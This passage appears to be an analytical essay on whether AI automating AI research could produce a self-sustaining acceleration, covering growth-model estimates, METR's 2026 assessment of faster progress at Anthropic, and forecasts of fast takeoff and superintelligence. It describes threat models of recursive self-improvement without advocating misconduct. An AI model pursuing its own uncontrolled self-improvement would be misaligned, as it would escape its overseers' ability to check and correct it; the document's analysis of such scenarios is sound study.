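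Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in large models. If researchers can learn the same thing from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. Better algorithms do not by themselves make this possible, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion, and companies have tended to use the savings to train better models. AI researchers would have to get better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments. Chan and colleagues note that people can already make some predictions from very small models, but may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales.

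### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback loop as it is now, while people still do much of the research. They multiply three elasticities:

r × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on AI capability)

Progress accelerates without outside help if the product is greater than 1. The estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to measure capability, a score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. One point is a modest step, equal to the gain from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 4.8.

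They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the stock of chips have all roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last term from the relation between training compute and ECI scores, which implies that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points. With an r of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is roughly 15% more research effort per ECI point.

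They then estimate how much effort each point has actually added. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI had no clear benefit for programmers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%.

The second row of the table below uses the smaller gains that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The other changes are also plausible, and some reverse the conclusion.

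| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| As Cunningham and colleagues calculate it | 9% | 15% |
| AI makes people 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not 4 times | 2–4% | 15% |
| The fourfold gain applies only to people's work, a third of research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 19% | 15% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 9% | 7% |

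Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the gain and the 16 points do not refer to the same system. But the 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest points to be worth more than the first ones. The tenfold rate of efficiency growth in the last row comes from a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers every stage of development. Its effect on the threshold shows that the conclusion depends as much on how one measures algorithmic efficiency as on how much AI helps researchers.

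These estimates may also understate how fast research effort is growing. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If algorithms did not improve much faster as a result, r has fallen below 1.

A small study by METR suggests that returns to this kind of effort can fall quickly. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Each 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour. The agents' first improvements cost much less, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, and a better model might find improvements they missed. Still, the pattern resembles the one for the Erdős problems, where much larger budgets added only a few solutions.

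### Two conditions and a coin toss

Tadepalli uses longer trends and separates how fast AI takes over human tasks from how fast it gets cheaper to run. An index such as the ECI combines the two. In Tadepalli's model, each has its own r, and both must exceed 1.

No published list shows which AI research tasks AI can do, so he estimates the first from METR's time horizon. This is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software rather than chips. From the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests, he calculates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a return of 3.45, far above the required 1.

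The calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. It also uses only 15 tasks longer than four hours, the longest taking 18.5 hours, to represent research projects that can last for months. But the return is high enough to allow for some large errors. It would still be about 1.4 if his lowest figure for the distribution of task lengths were correct and everything else stayed the same.

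The second return is 1.07, barely above the threshold. It combines four widely differing estimates of how fast efficiency improves. The falling price of running freely available models implies a return of 1.4 by itself, while the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale imply 0.1. Tadepalli gave the prices half the weight and divided the rest equally among the other three. Without the figure from Gundlach and colleagues, the result would have been about 1.26, so how far the return exceeds the threshold depends on a judgement about how to weight the sources.

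To account for the uncertainty, he ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the plausible range of each input. Both conditions held in 49% of them. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency growth matters most. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

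His model omits the computing power needed for experiments, and including it could only make an explosion less likely. The model also omits the possibility that AI becomes much better than people at choosing what to study, which could make an explosion more likely.

### Why the estimates disagree

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, estimating in a September 2026 guest post on the economics blog Noahpinion that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. He argues that benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness for research, because OpenAI's models reliably complete the company's own research tasks without help only when those tasks would take a person about 15 minutes.

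Fairly small changes in the inputs can account for much of the difference between Naam's figure and the seemingly much higher one from Cunningham and colleagues. Their loop would have to strengthen by a factor of less than two, but two of the less favourable rows in the table above imply that it is roughly 4 to 7 times too weak. Naam himself says he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

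| Source | Data | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | chess software | r of 0.83 | one narrow, old field |
| Ho and Whitfill | three AI subfields, with published authors as effort | r of 1.2 to 1.9 | chips grew at the same time |
| Gundlach and colleagues | retrained older model designs | most efficiency gains depend on scale | projects from smaller models to leading ones |
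| Whitfill and Wu | four companies, 2014–2024 | σ of 2.6 or about 0 | research computing assumed, not observed |
| Cunningham and colleagues | ECI scores and staff surveys | 9% per point, with 15% needed | self-reported productivity |
| Tadepalli | efficiency estimates and METR time horizons | both conditions hold in 49% of simulations | no computing for experiments |
| Naam | company data and benchmarks | loop 5 to 10 times too weak | describes present systems |

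Some of these results are compatible because they describe different stages of automation. The estimates of r by Ho and Whitfill matter most once AI does all the research, when doubling efficiency would double the workforce. Cunningham and colleagues describe the present, when doubling efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so the total increase is a little under half. Both could be right. If so, the loop is too weak today but would become strong enough as AI took over the rest of the research.

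The disagreement about chips is more serious, because it would remain even after full automation. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates imply that an acceleration is likely if AI researchers don't need additional experiments. If experiments have to grow along with the researchers, as in Whitfill and Wu's second calculation, even an r of 1.9 would not be enough to produce an acceleration.

More years of the same data would not resolve this if companies keep adding researchers and chips at the same time. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a company randomly gives some teams more researchers and others more computing power, then compares their progress. Adding people would be expensive, but a company could vary the amount of AI labour instead. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power,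 or both, although METR's programmers have shown how unreliable such judgements can be.

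## Measured speed-up inside AI companies

An AI company can notice that its models are improving faster than before without knowing r. Outsiders can rarely check this, because they see neither the company's newest models nor its internal data. In August 2026, Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that ran the trials with programmers, examine some of its records. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Most of the staff who worked on it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

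### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time on its study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about 15 interviews with employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

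METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and other evidence, much of the latter confidential, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

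The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. An index like this also needs an assumption about how difficulty is distributed among benchmark tasks, since solving a few very hard tasks may represent more progress than solving many easy ones. Under other assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

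The result also depends partly on models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had already reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

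Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview brought more than eight months' worth of progress. One unusually large model might produce such a jump, whereas a lasting change of pace suggests that the company's research has sped up. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out a jump alone. But in *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump plus a smaller change of pace, to 1.63 times the old one, also fits quite well.

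### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had to separate AI's contribution from other causes largely by elimination. Faster growth in training compute was an obvious possible cause, because it should give a company better models sooner even if its researchers work as before. METR is confident that this does not explain the acceleration. It then asked whether AI could plausibly have had so large an effect, and found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling.

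One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration, and METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the figure.

If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI would therefore multiply the pace of progress by about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). The same calculation gives 1.2 at the bottom of METR's range and 2.1 at the top.

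METR ruled out *faster* growth in training compute, but Anthropic kept adding chips throughout, so the assessment does not test whether progress could double, or even continue, with a fixed number of chips. Extra computing for experiments and for running AI agents may also have contributed to the speed-up.

The most serious weakness is that Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes a statement in which he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders cannot propose others without seeing it. However, METR's team had not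 expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so its finding probably does not just reflect its expectations.

METR also warns that the AECI consists of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how much better the models have become at research. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterwards look like an acceleration. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations for the gap. Either Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

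There may also be errors in the other direction. Some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and METR thinks the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world impact.

### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. In informal polls in October, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. They answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the answers were exactly right, progress might be only twice as fast.

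Suppose a 100-day project consists of 55 days of work and 45 days of waiting for training runs and experiments to finish. If AI makes people work 12 times as fast, the work takes less than five days but the waiting still takes 45, so the project finishes in about 50 days, only twice as fast as before. Researchers can start other projects while they wait, but those projects need chips too.

The growth model gives a similar result. If people's work has a weight of one third in research effort and chips have the rest, 12 times as much work raises total effort only 2.3-fold (the cube root of 12). With a λ of 0.6, progress would be 1.6 times as fast.

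When AI makes work easier, people also take on less valuable tasks. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. They presumably used to skip the least promising ideas, so the extra experiments are probably worth less on average. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew how often people overestimate these gains.

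*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies a stricter test to one such claim, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff had reported earlier. If AI made labour four times as fast, Anthropic would be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered this very unlikely.

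Counting code is also an unreliable way to measure the speed-up. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers were producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to estimate how much the increase raises a researcher's effective output. He assumed that each line was as useful as before, and every model gave a gain of more than twofold. Others at METR disagree. His assumption looks doubtful given the GitHub study, in which developers saved far more code but published only 30% more releases.

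### Anthropic's own measures

METR had criticized Anthropic's use of employee surveys before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what the company's February risk report said about automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. METR objected to the survey's sample size and to the framing and coarseness of its questions. It also thought Anthropic had neglected the possibility of a substantial acceleration at an earlier stage of automation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the company had relied heavily on unpublished evidence. METR's November assessment also relies on unpublished evidence, but in that case an outside group examined it.

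By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because the models did so well on its most concrete tests that the scores no longer captured further improvement. Anthropic expressed even less confidence in a private version of the August report. According to Brinsa, its central estimate there was just below a twofold speed-up, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators, and later said that the public version understated the acceleration.

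The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Ahead of its planned stock-market flotation, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

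Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR's central estimate supports her, but its range of 1.3 to 3 leaves considerable doubt. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands relative to its policy.

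Anthropic's R&D Automation Index instead measures the share of the company's AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. By the company's figures, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models as raters, so a change in the models could look like a change in the work. Extrapolating from these figures, the commentator Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027.

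Even if the ratings are accurate, they do not measure the speed of research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would also have to help people considerably with the other 74%. This is consistent with METR's interviews, which suggested that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

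Naam reads OpenAI's data less favourably, finding that results on the company's real research tasks have been roughly flat. Those tasks measure what a model can do by itself, so the gains from AI assistance could still be growing. The results also come from a different company. But they support his view that benchmarks overstate AI's usefulness for research.

### The steady public trend

The public record does not show a doubling in the pace of AI progress since 2025. The best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the pace since 2024.

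Epoch AI found that the index's growth rate had risen earlier, by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In a separate comparison of four measures of progress, it found strong evidence of acceleration in three, and a pair of straight lines fitted those three best. AI did little of the research in early 2024, so the pace of progress can almost double for reasons unrelated to AI improving itself, and then stay at the new level for years.

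Several explanations could reconcile a steady public trend with a doubling at Anthropic. On dprkay's reading, the recent trend in METR's chart is 29 points a year. Dividing by 1.9 gives about 15 points a year before October 2025. If the two indexes use comparable scales, Anthropic first matched the pace of the public frontier and then doubled it. Secret models probably explain only a small part of the difference, because two of them scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public Anthropic models with the same dates, equivalent to about three weeks of progress. The indexes may measure different skills, or Anthropic may have been catching up with a rival, in which case it could improve much faster than before without raising the best score in the industry.

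In later work on public models, METR concludes that the abilities most relevant to AI research are advancing quickly but also getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Why a doubling does not prove a self-sustaining loop

Suppose AI raises a company's research effort 3.2-fold and then stops getting more useful to researchers. With a λ of 0.6, the pace of progress doubles at first, then falls back because the company reaches harder problems sooner. If added people and chips continue to triple research effort every year, the pace will be only 1.35 times its old level after one year and 1.15 times after two. Anthropic's faster pace appears to have lasted about a year. If it did, and if AI is the main cause, AI has probably kept adding to research effort rather than raising it only once.

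Progress could permanently double in speed even if the loop did not sustain itself. Suppose growth in people and chips would by itself improve a company's models by 15 points a year, and each point of progress made AI useful enough to bring another half point. The 15 points would bring another 7.5, which would bring another 3.75, and so on, for a total of 30. The company would move twice as fast for as long as it kept adding people and chips at the old rate. If it stopped, each round of progress would be half the size of the last, and progress would die away. Progress would continue without that growth only if each point brought at least one more.

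If AI multiplies Anthropic's progress by 1.7, as METR's central figures imply, the feedback is about 0.4 points for each point. At the top of METR's range, it is about 0.5. Both are below 1, as is the 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9% and 15%. These estimates could be too low because they assume that today's AI has already had its full effect on progress, but a new idea may take months to reach a finished model. If the true feedback were above 1, progress would also double in speed before becoming three or four times as fast.

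Only later measurements can show whether the feedback is weak or self-sustaining. If it is weak, the AECI should keep rising by a roughly constant number of points a year as long as the numbers of people and chips grow at their old rates. If it is self-sustaining, the yearly gain should keep increasing. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment and it is not confident of the result. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to AI far beyond human ability within a year. METR's data cover roughly one year of faster progress, which is too short to show whether the acceleration compounds.

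## How forecasts of fast takeoff use the relation

Anthropic's period of faster progress has lasted only about a year, so anyone forecasting a takeoff must assume how thinking power will relate to innovation after that. Forecasts include this assumption in different places, and some change enormously if the assumption does.

### One system or a whole economy

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about takeoff on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to redesign itself would differ from all earlier inventors. People had improved their tools and institutions, but always with the same brains, whereas each improvement to such an AI would improve the mind that designed the next one. He expected the process either to stall quickly or to take off abruptly. He thought steady progress was unlikely because returns would have to diminish at exactly the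 right rate.

In the growth model, that coincidence is an r of exactly 1, which is unlikely. But values close to 1 lead to much less dramatic differences than Yudkowsky's argument implies, because growth that accelerates and growth that slows would look similar for years. If λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of technology takes a year, a thousandfold gain takes about 8.5 years with an r of 1.1, where growth accelerates, and 12.4 years with an r of 0.9, where it slows.

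Hanson saw innovation as many small improvements that spread through an economy of specialists who copy and trade with one another. He thought that an AI, too, would need a lot of accumulated knowledge as well as a good design, so one project was unlikely to outgrow the rest of the world. In the loop, a project would therefore get back only part of what it puts in. If a laboratory produces 1% of the improvements it depends on, doubling its research speeds up its own progress by 1%. If it produces half of them, the gain is 50%. Hanson still thought the world economy might one day double in weeks, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether a single system could grow that fast alone.

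Both have turned out to be partly right. A few companies lead AI progress, but they got there by spending enormous sums on chips, not with one brilliant design. Ideas still spread quickly. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models are four months behind the best closed ones. But if a company's progress became ten times faster and its rivals stayed four months behind, its lead would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace.

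### Bostrom's ratio

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) puts the relation into a single fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence. In Bostrom's main example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

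These numbers follow from three assumptions. Human designers supply a constant amount of effort, the machine supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence (I), and recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, in proportion to 1/I. If the machine and its human designers contribute equally at the start, and I is 1 at that point, the equation is:

rate of change in I per month = (1 + I) × I / 26

Only recalcitrance varies in the table. The last column gives the equivalent r in the growth model, assuming researchers never duplicate each other's work.

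| Recalcitrance as I grows | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls in proportion to 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months | no limit (β is 0) |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years | 1 |
| rises in proportion to I | 15 months | over 2,000 years | 0.5 |

The assumption barely affects the time to the first doubling, but it almost entirely determines the time to a thousandfold gain. Bostrom's choice, in the top row, is equivalent to Romer's assumption that ideas never get harder to find.

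Bostrom supported this assumption with Moore's law, supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad objects that research on chips rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The objection is weaker than Thorstad thinks, because recalcitrance is the effort needed for each unit gained, not for each doubling. A doubling in 2014 took 18 times as much research as in 1971 but added over a million times as many transistors, so the effort per transistor had fallen steeply. If intelligence behaved like chip density, with an r of 5, it would still reach infinity in Bostrom's equation, after about 23 months instead of 18.

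Thorstad's other objection is much stronger. The number of transistors on a leading chip grew about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Moore's law is therefore weak evidence about the recalcitrance of intelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a new AI could make quick gains by reading the Library of Congress or moving to better hardware. Thorstad finds such gains plausible but sees no reason to think they would be large and lasting enough to produce a superintelligence.

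### Partial automation

Later models replaced recalcitrance with quantities that researchers can try to estimate. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) covers better hardware, better software and growth in spending on chips. It assumes that AI takes over research and other work gradually. The relation between thinking power and innovation enters the model twice, in how far automated work can replace human work and in how much progress the resulting research brings.

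Tadepalli counts this model among those with a σ of 0.5 to 0.67. At a σ of 0.5, if people can move to the remaining tasks, unlimited AI labour on a fifth of research tasks raises total research by at most 56%. Automating half of the tasks raises it at most fourfold, and automating four fifths raises it at most 25-fold. Most of the gain comes late, but a good part of it comes before AI can do every task. The early gains also use up some of the easier ideas, so full automation changes the pace of progress less abruptly than it would if AI had done no research before.

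### The jump and what follows it

Eth and Davidson assume that AI research is already fully automated and ask whether progress then keeps accelerating with a fixed stock of chips. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown, and conclude that software has probably improved faster. According to Tadepalli's summary, this puts r between 1 and 4. If they are right, the first systems able to do all AI research could produce dramatically better ones within months.

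Knowing that r is above 1 is not enough to predict how far or how fast the process would go. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) therefore adds two quantities: the initial jump in the pace of software progress and the distance to the best physically possible software.

Their scenario starts with AI that can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This is 900 times as much labour, but in their median case software progress becomes only eight times as fast, because the chips for experiments do not increase. The implied elasticity is about 0.3. They consider anything from a twofold to a 32-fold speed-up possible. After the jump, each doubling of software takes longer or shorter than the last by a constant factor:

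next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour, and r is adjusted for the fixed chips. Their range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The table applies the formula, with p at 0.3, to a gain equal to three years of recent AI progress. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI's effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) has grown tenfold a year, with half of the progress due to software. Three years of that growth is a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings.

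| r | Twofold initial speed-up | Eightfold | 32-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 18 years | 4.4 years | 13 months |
| 0.7 | 4.6 years | 14 months | 3.5 months |
| 1 | 3 years | 9 months | 2.3 months |
| 1.2 | 2.6 years | 8 months | 1.9 months |
| 3.6 | 20 months | 5 months | 1.3 months |

The size of the jump matters at least as much as r. With an eightfold jump, raising r from 0.7 to 1.2 shortens the time by less than half, even though progress slows down at 0.7 and accelerates at 1.2. With a twofold jump and an r of 1, AI would improve no faster than it does now, because faster software progress would only make up for the lack of growth in chips.

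The times in the table are somewhat too short because the calculation leaves out the ceiling on software. In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls a little with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling, which they place between 6 and 16 tenfold gains above the starting point. If the ceiling is 6 tenfold gains away, r would have halved by the end of the ten doublings.

They draw all these quantities at random from their ranges and find about a 60% chance that software alone will compress at least three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it will compress at least ten. For comparison, it took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and another three to get to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Thirty years of progress in one year would require a major change in how AI works, or far more room for improvement than they assume.

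Davidson and Houlden call all this a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The ceiling is its least certain part, because it rests largely on guesses about how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency. In an online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of them accepted that the true uncertainty is much wider than the simulations allow, so very dramatic outcomes should be given a higher probability.

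Assuming that labour and chips have a σ of 1 could cause errors in the other direction. With the σ of 0.5 and λ of 0.6 from the section on growth theory, the jump would be only about 50%. This is below the lowest value they consider, and r would then act on a very small jump.

### Research judgement as a way around the chips

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. The group based its takeoff forecast less on r than on estimates of how long people would need to develop superhuman AI without help from AI, and then shortened those estimates to account for that help. According to Davidson and Houlden, the median forecast was eight months from a superhuman programmer to a superintelligent AI researcher, and five more to superintelligence in every field. They equate the first step with roughly six years of progress in eight months, and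 give about a 20% probability to a takeoff faster than the forecast as a whole.

The group's later model relies more on growth theory. It separates the number of experiments a company can run, which depends on programming labour and chips, from research judgement, which determines how much the company learns from each experiment. A company with better judgement chooses more informative experiments and learns more from the results.

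The difference between running more experiments and making each one more useful matters most when chips are scarce. With a σ of 0.5, unlimited programmers can at most double the number of experiments. If better judgement also makes each experiment four times as useful, research effort rises eightfold. With a λ of 0.6, progress then becomes 3.5 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times without the better judgement. AI could then speed up its own development mainly by wasting fewer experiments. For the acceleration to continue, judgement has to improve faster than useful ideas become harder to find.

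Nobody knows how much room there is for this. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI was sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. But in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents that could do all the engineering still made no substantial progress on open questions. Judging a list of ideas is also easier than thinking of a good one. I therefore expect judgement to relax the limit on experiments, but I doubt it could remove it, because some results are impossible to predict without running the experiment.

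### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues recently projected that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about 1.5 years if AI did all AI research and r stayed near the estimates of Ho and Whitfill.

The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, which gives an r of about 1.4. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times as fast after 8.5 doublings. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as recent estimates suggest, all 8.5 take about 17 months.

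Chan and colleagues condition their forecast on the workforce of AI researchers growing in proportion to software quality, r staying at its current value, and neither chips nor data becoming a bottleneck. They accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

The result also depends on the unusually high λ. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, progress would take about three years to become ten times as fast. Software would have to improve almost a millionfold in that time, compared with about 360-fold in the original calculation. At the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, software reaches its ceiling after a millionfold improvement.

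If r is below 1, progress is projected to slow down instead of speeding up. Suppose λ is still 1.40 but β is 1.75, so that r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes 27% longer than the last. The first three take 4.5, 5.7 and 7.3 months. After about 17 months, progress has slowed to half its original pace, whereas the earlier projection had it ten times as fast by then.

But Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, which leaves out the jump in speed when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people. For the first year or so, that jump can matter more than whether r exceeds 1. With an r of 0.8, if progress first becomes eight times as fast, as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, the first doubling takes 17 days and software improves about 380-fold in 14 months. That is slightly more improvement than in the original projection, and it happens sooner. By then, however, progress is back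 to today's pace and still slowing, whereas in the original projection it is ten times as fast as today and still accelerating.

Training time is a problem for the faster forecasts. If progress were ten times as fast, software quality would double every two weeks, and if training runs still took three months, each new model would have to be about a hundred times as good as the last. Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could keep shortening the time between generations indefinitely. He expects growth to speed up while generations get shorter, then settle at a very fast but steady rate, and finally level off. He suggests requiring leading companies to report the time between their generations.

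### Adding chips and the rest of the economy

AI could speed up its own development through hardware as well as software, by designing better chips and by bringing in income to pay for more of them. Davidson, Basil Halperin and colleagues combine these feedback loops in *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (2026). They find, according to Chan and colleagues, that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks remain hard to automate.

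A simplified version shows why linked loops are easier to sustain. Suppose AI does all the research in both fields, and the amount of AI labour is the efficiency of software multiplied by the power of the chips. Progress in either field then increases the labour available to both, and growth accelerates if the two values of r add up to more than 1. For example, if r is 0.7 for software and 0.4 for hardware, growth would slow in either field alone but accelerate with the two linked.

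The historical r for chip density is about 5, which on this test would make an acceleration almost independent of software. That result is too optimistic, because density is not the same as computing power per dollar, and chip makers also needed increasingly expensive factories. Hardware also improves much more slowly than software, because new chips must be manufactured before they can run AI researchers. The combined loop makes an eventual acceleration more likely, but it adds little to the case for a takeoff within months.

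### Thorstad's case and the replies

Thorstad argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth these forecasts need, in which self-improving AI quickly becomes orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers this claim extraordinary, so a few suggestive facts or a proof that such growth is possible would not be enough. Rapid growth often stops, as it did for world population. Ideas get harder to find, one persistent bottleneck can slow the whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. Even a small decline in research productivity becomes large over many rounds of improvement.

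He adds, citing figures from Thompson and colleagues, that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance. If intelligence works the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

The best reply to the last point is that the result depends on the scale, as Ord notes of the logarithmic chess ratings. Linear gains can also be enough for a feedback loop. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If each point adds 9% to research effort, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a year's gain multiplies that effort by 3.6. At 15% per point, it multiplies it by eight. Linear gains on the index therefore produce exponential growth in research effort, as long as each point continues to add the same percentage.

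The newer models also include diminishing returns, through β. To show that these diminishing returns prevent an acceleration, Thorstad would need evidence that r is below 1, but estimates of r for AI fall on both sides of 1. Most of these estimates appeared after his article. They make an acceleration look much less extraordinary than it did when Bostrom and Chalmers were the idea's main defenders, but they are not strong enough to show that it will happen.

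Thorstad's objections about bottlenecks are stronger, because the most optimistic projections assume that chips and training time will not limit progress. He also seems right that nobody has shown that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. But a reader could accept almost everything he says about superintelligence and still expect three years of progress in one year. That requires only about ten doublings of software, and it would already be a fast takeoff by most forecasters' standards.

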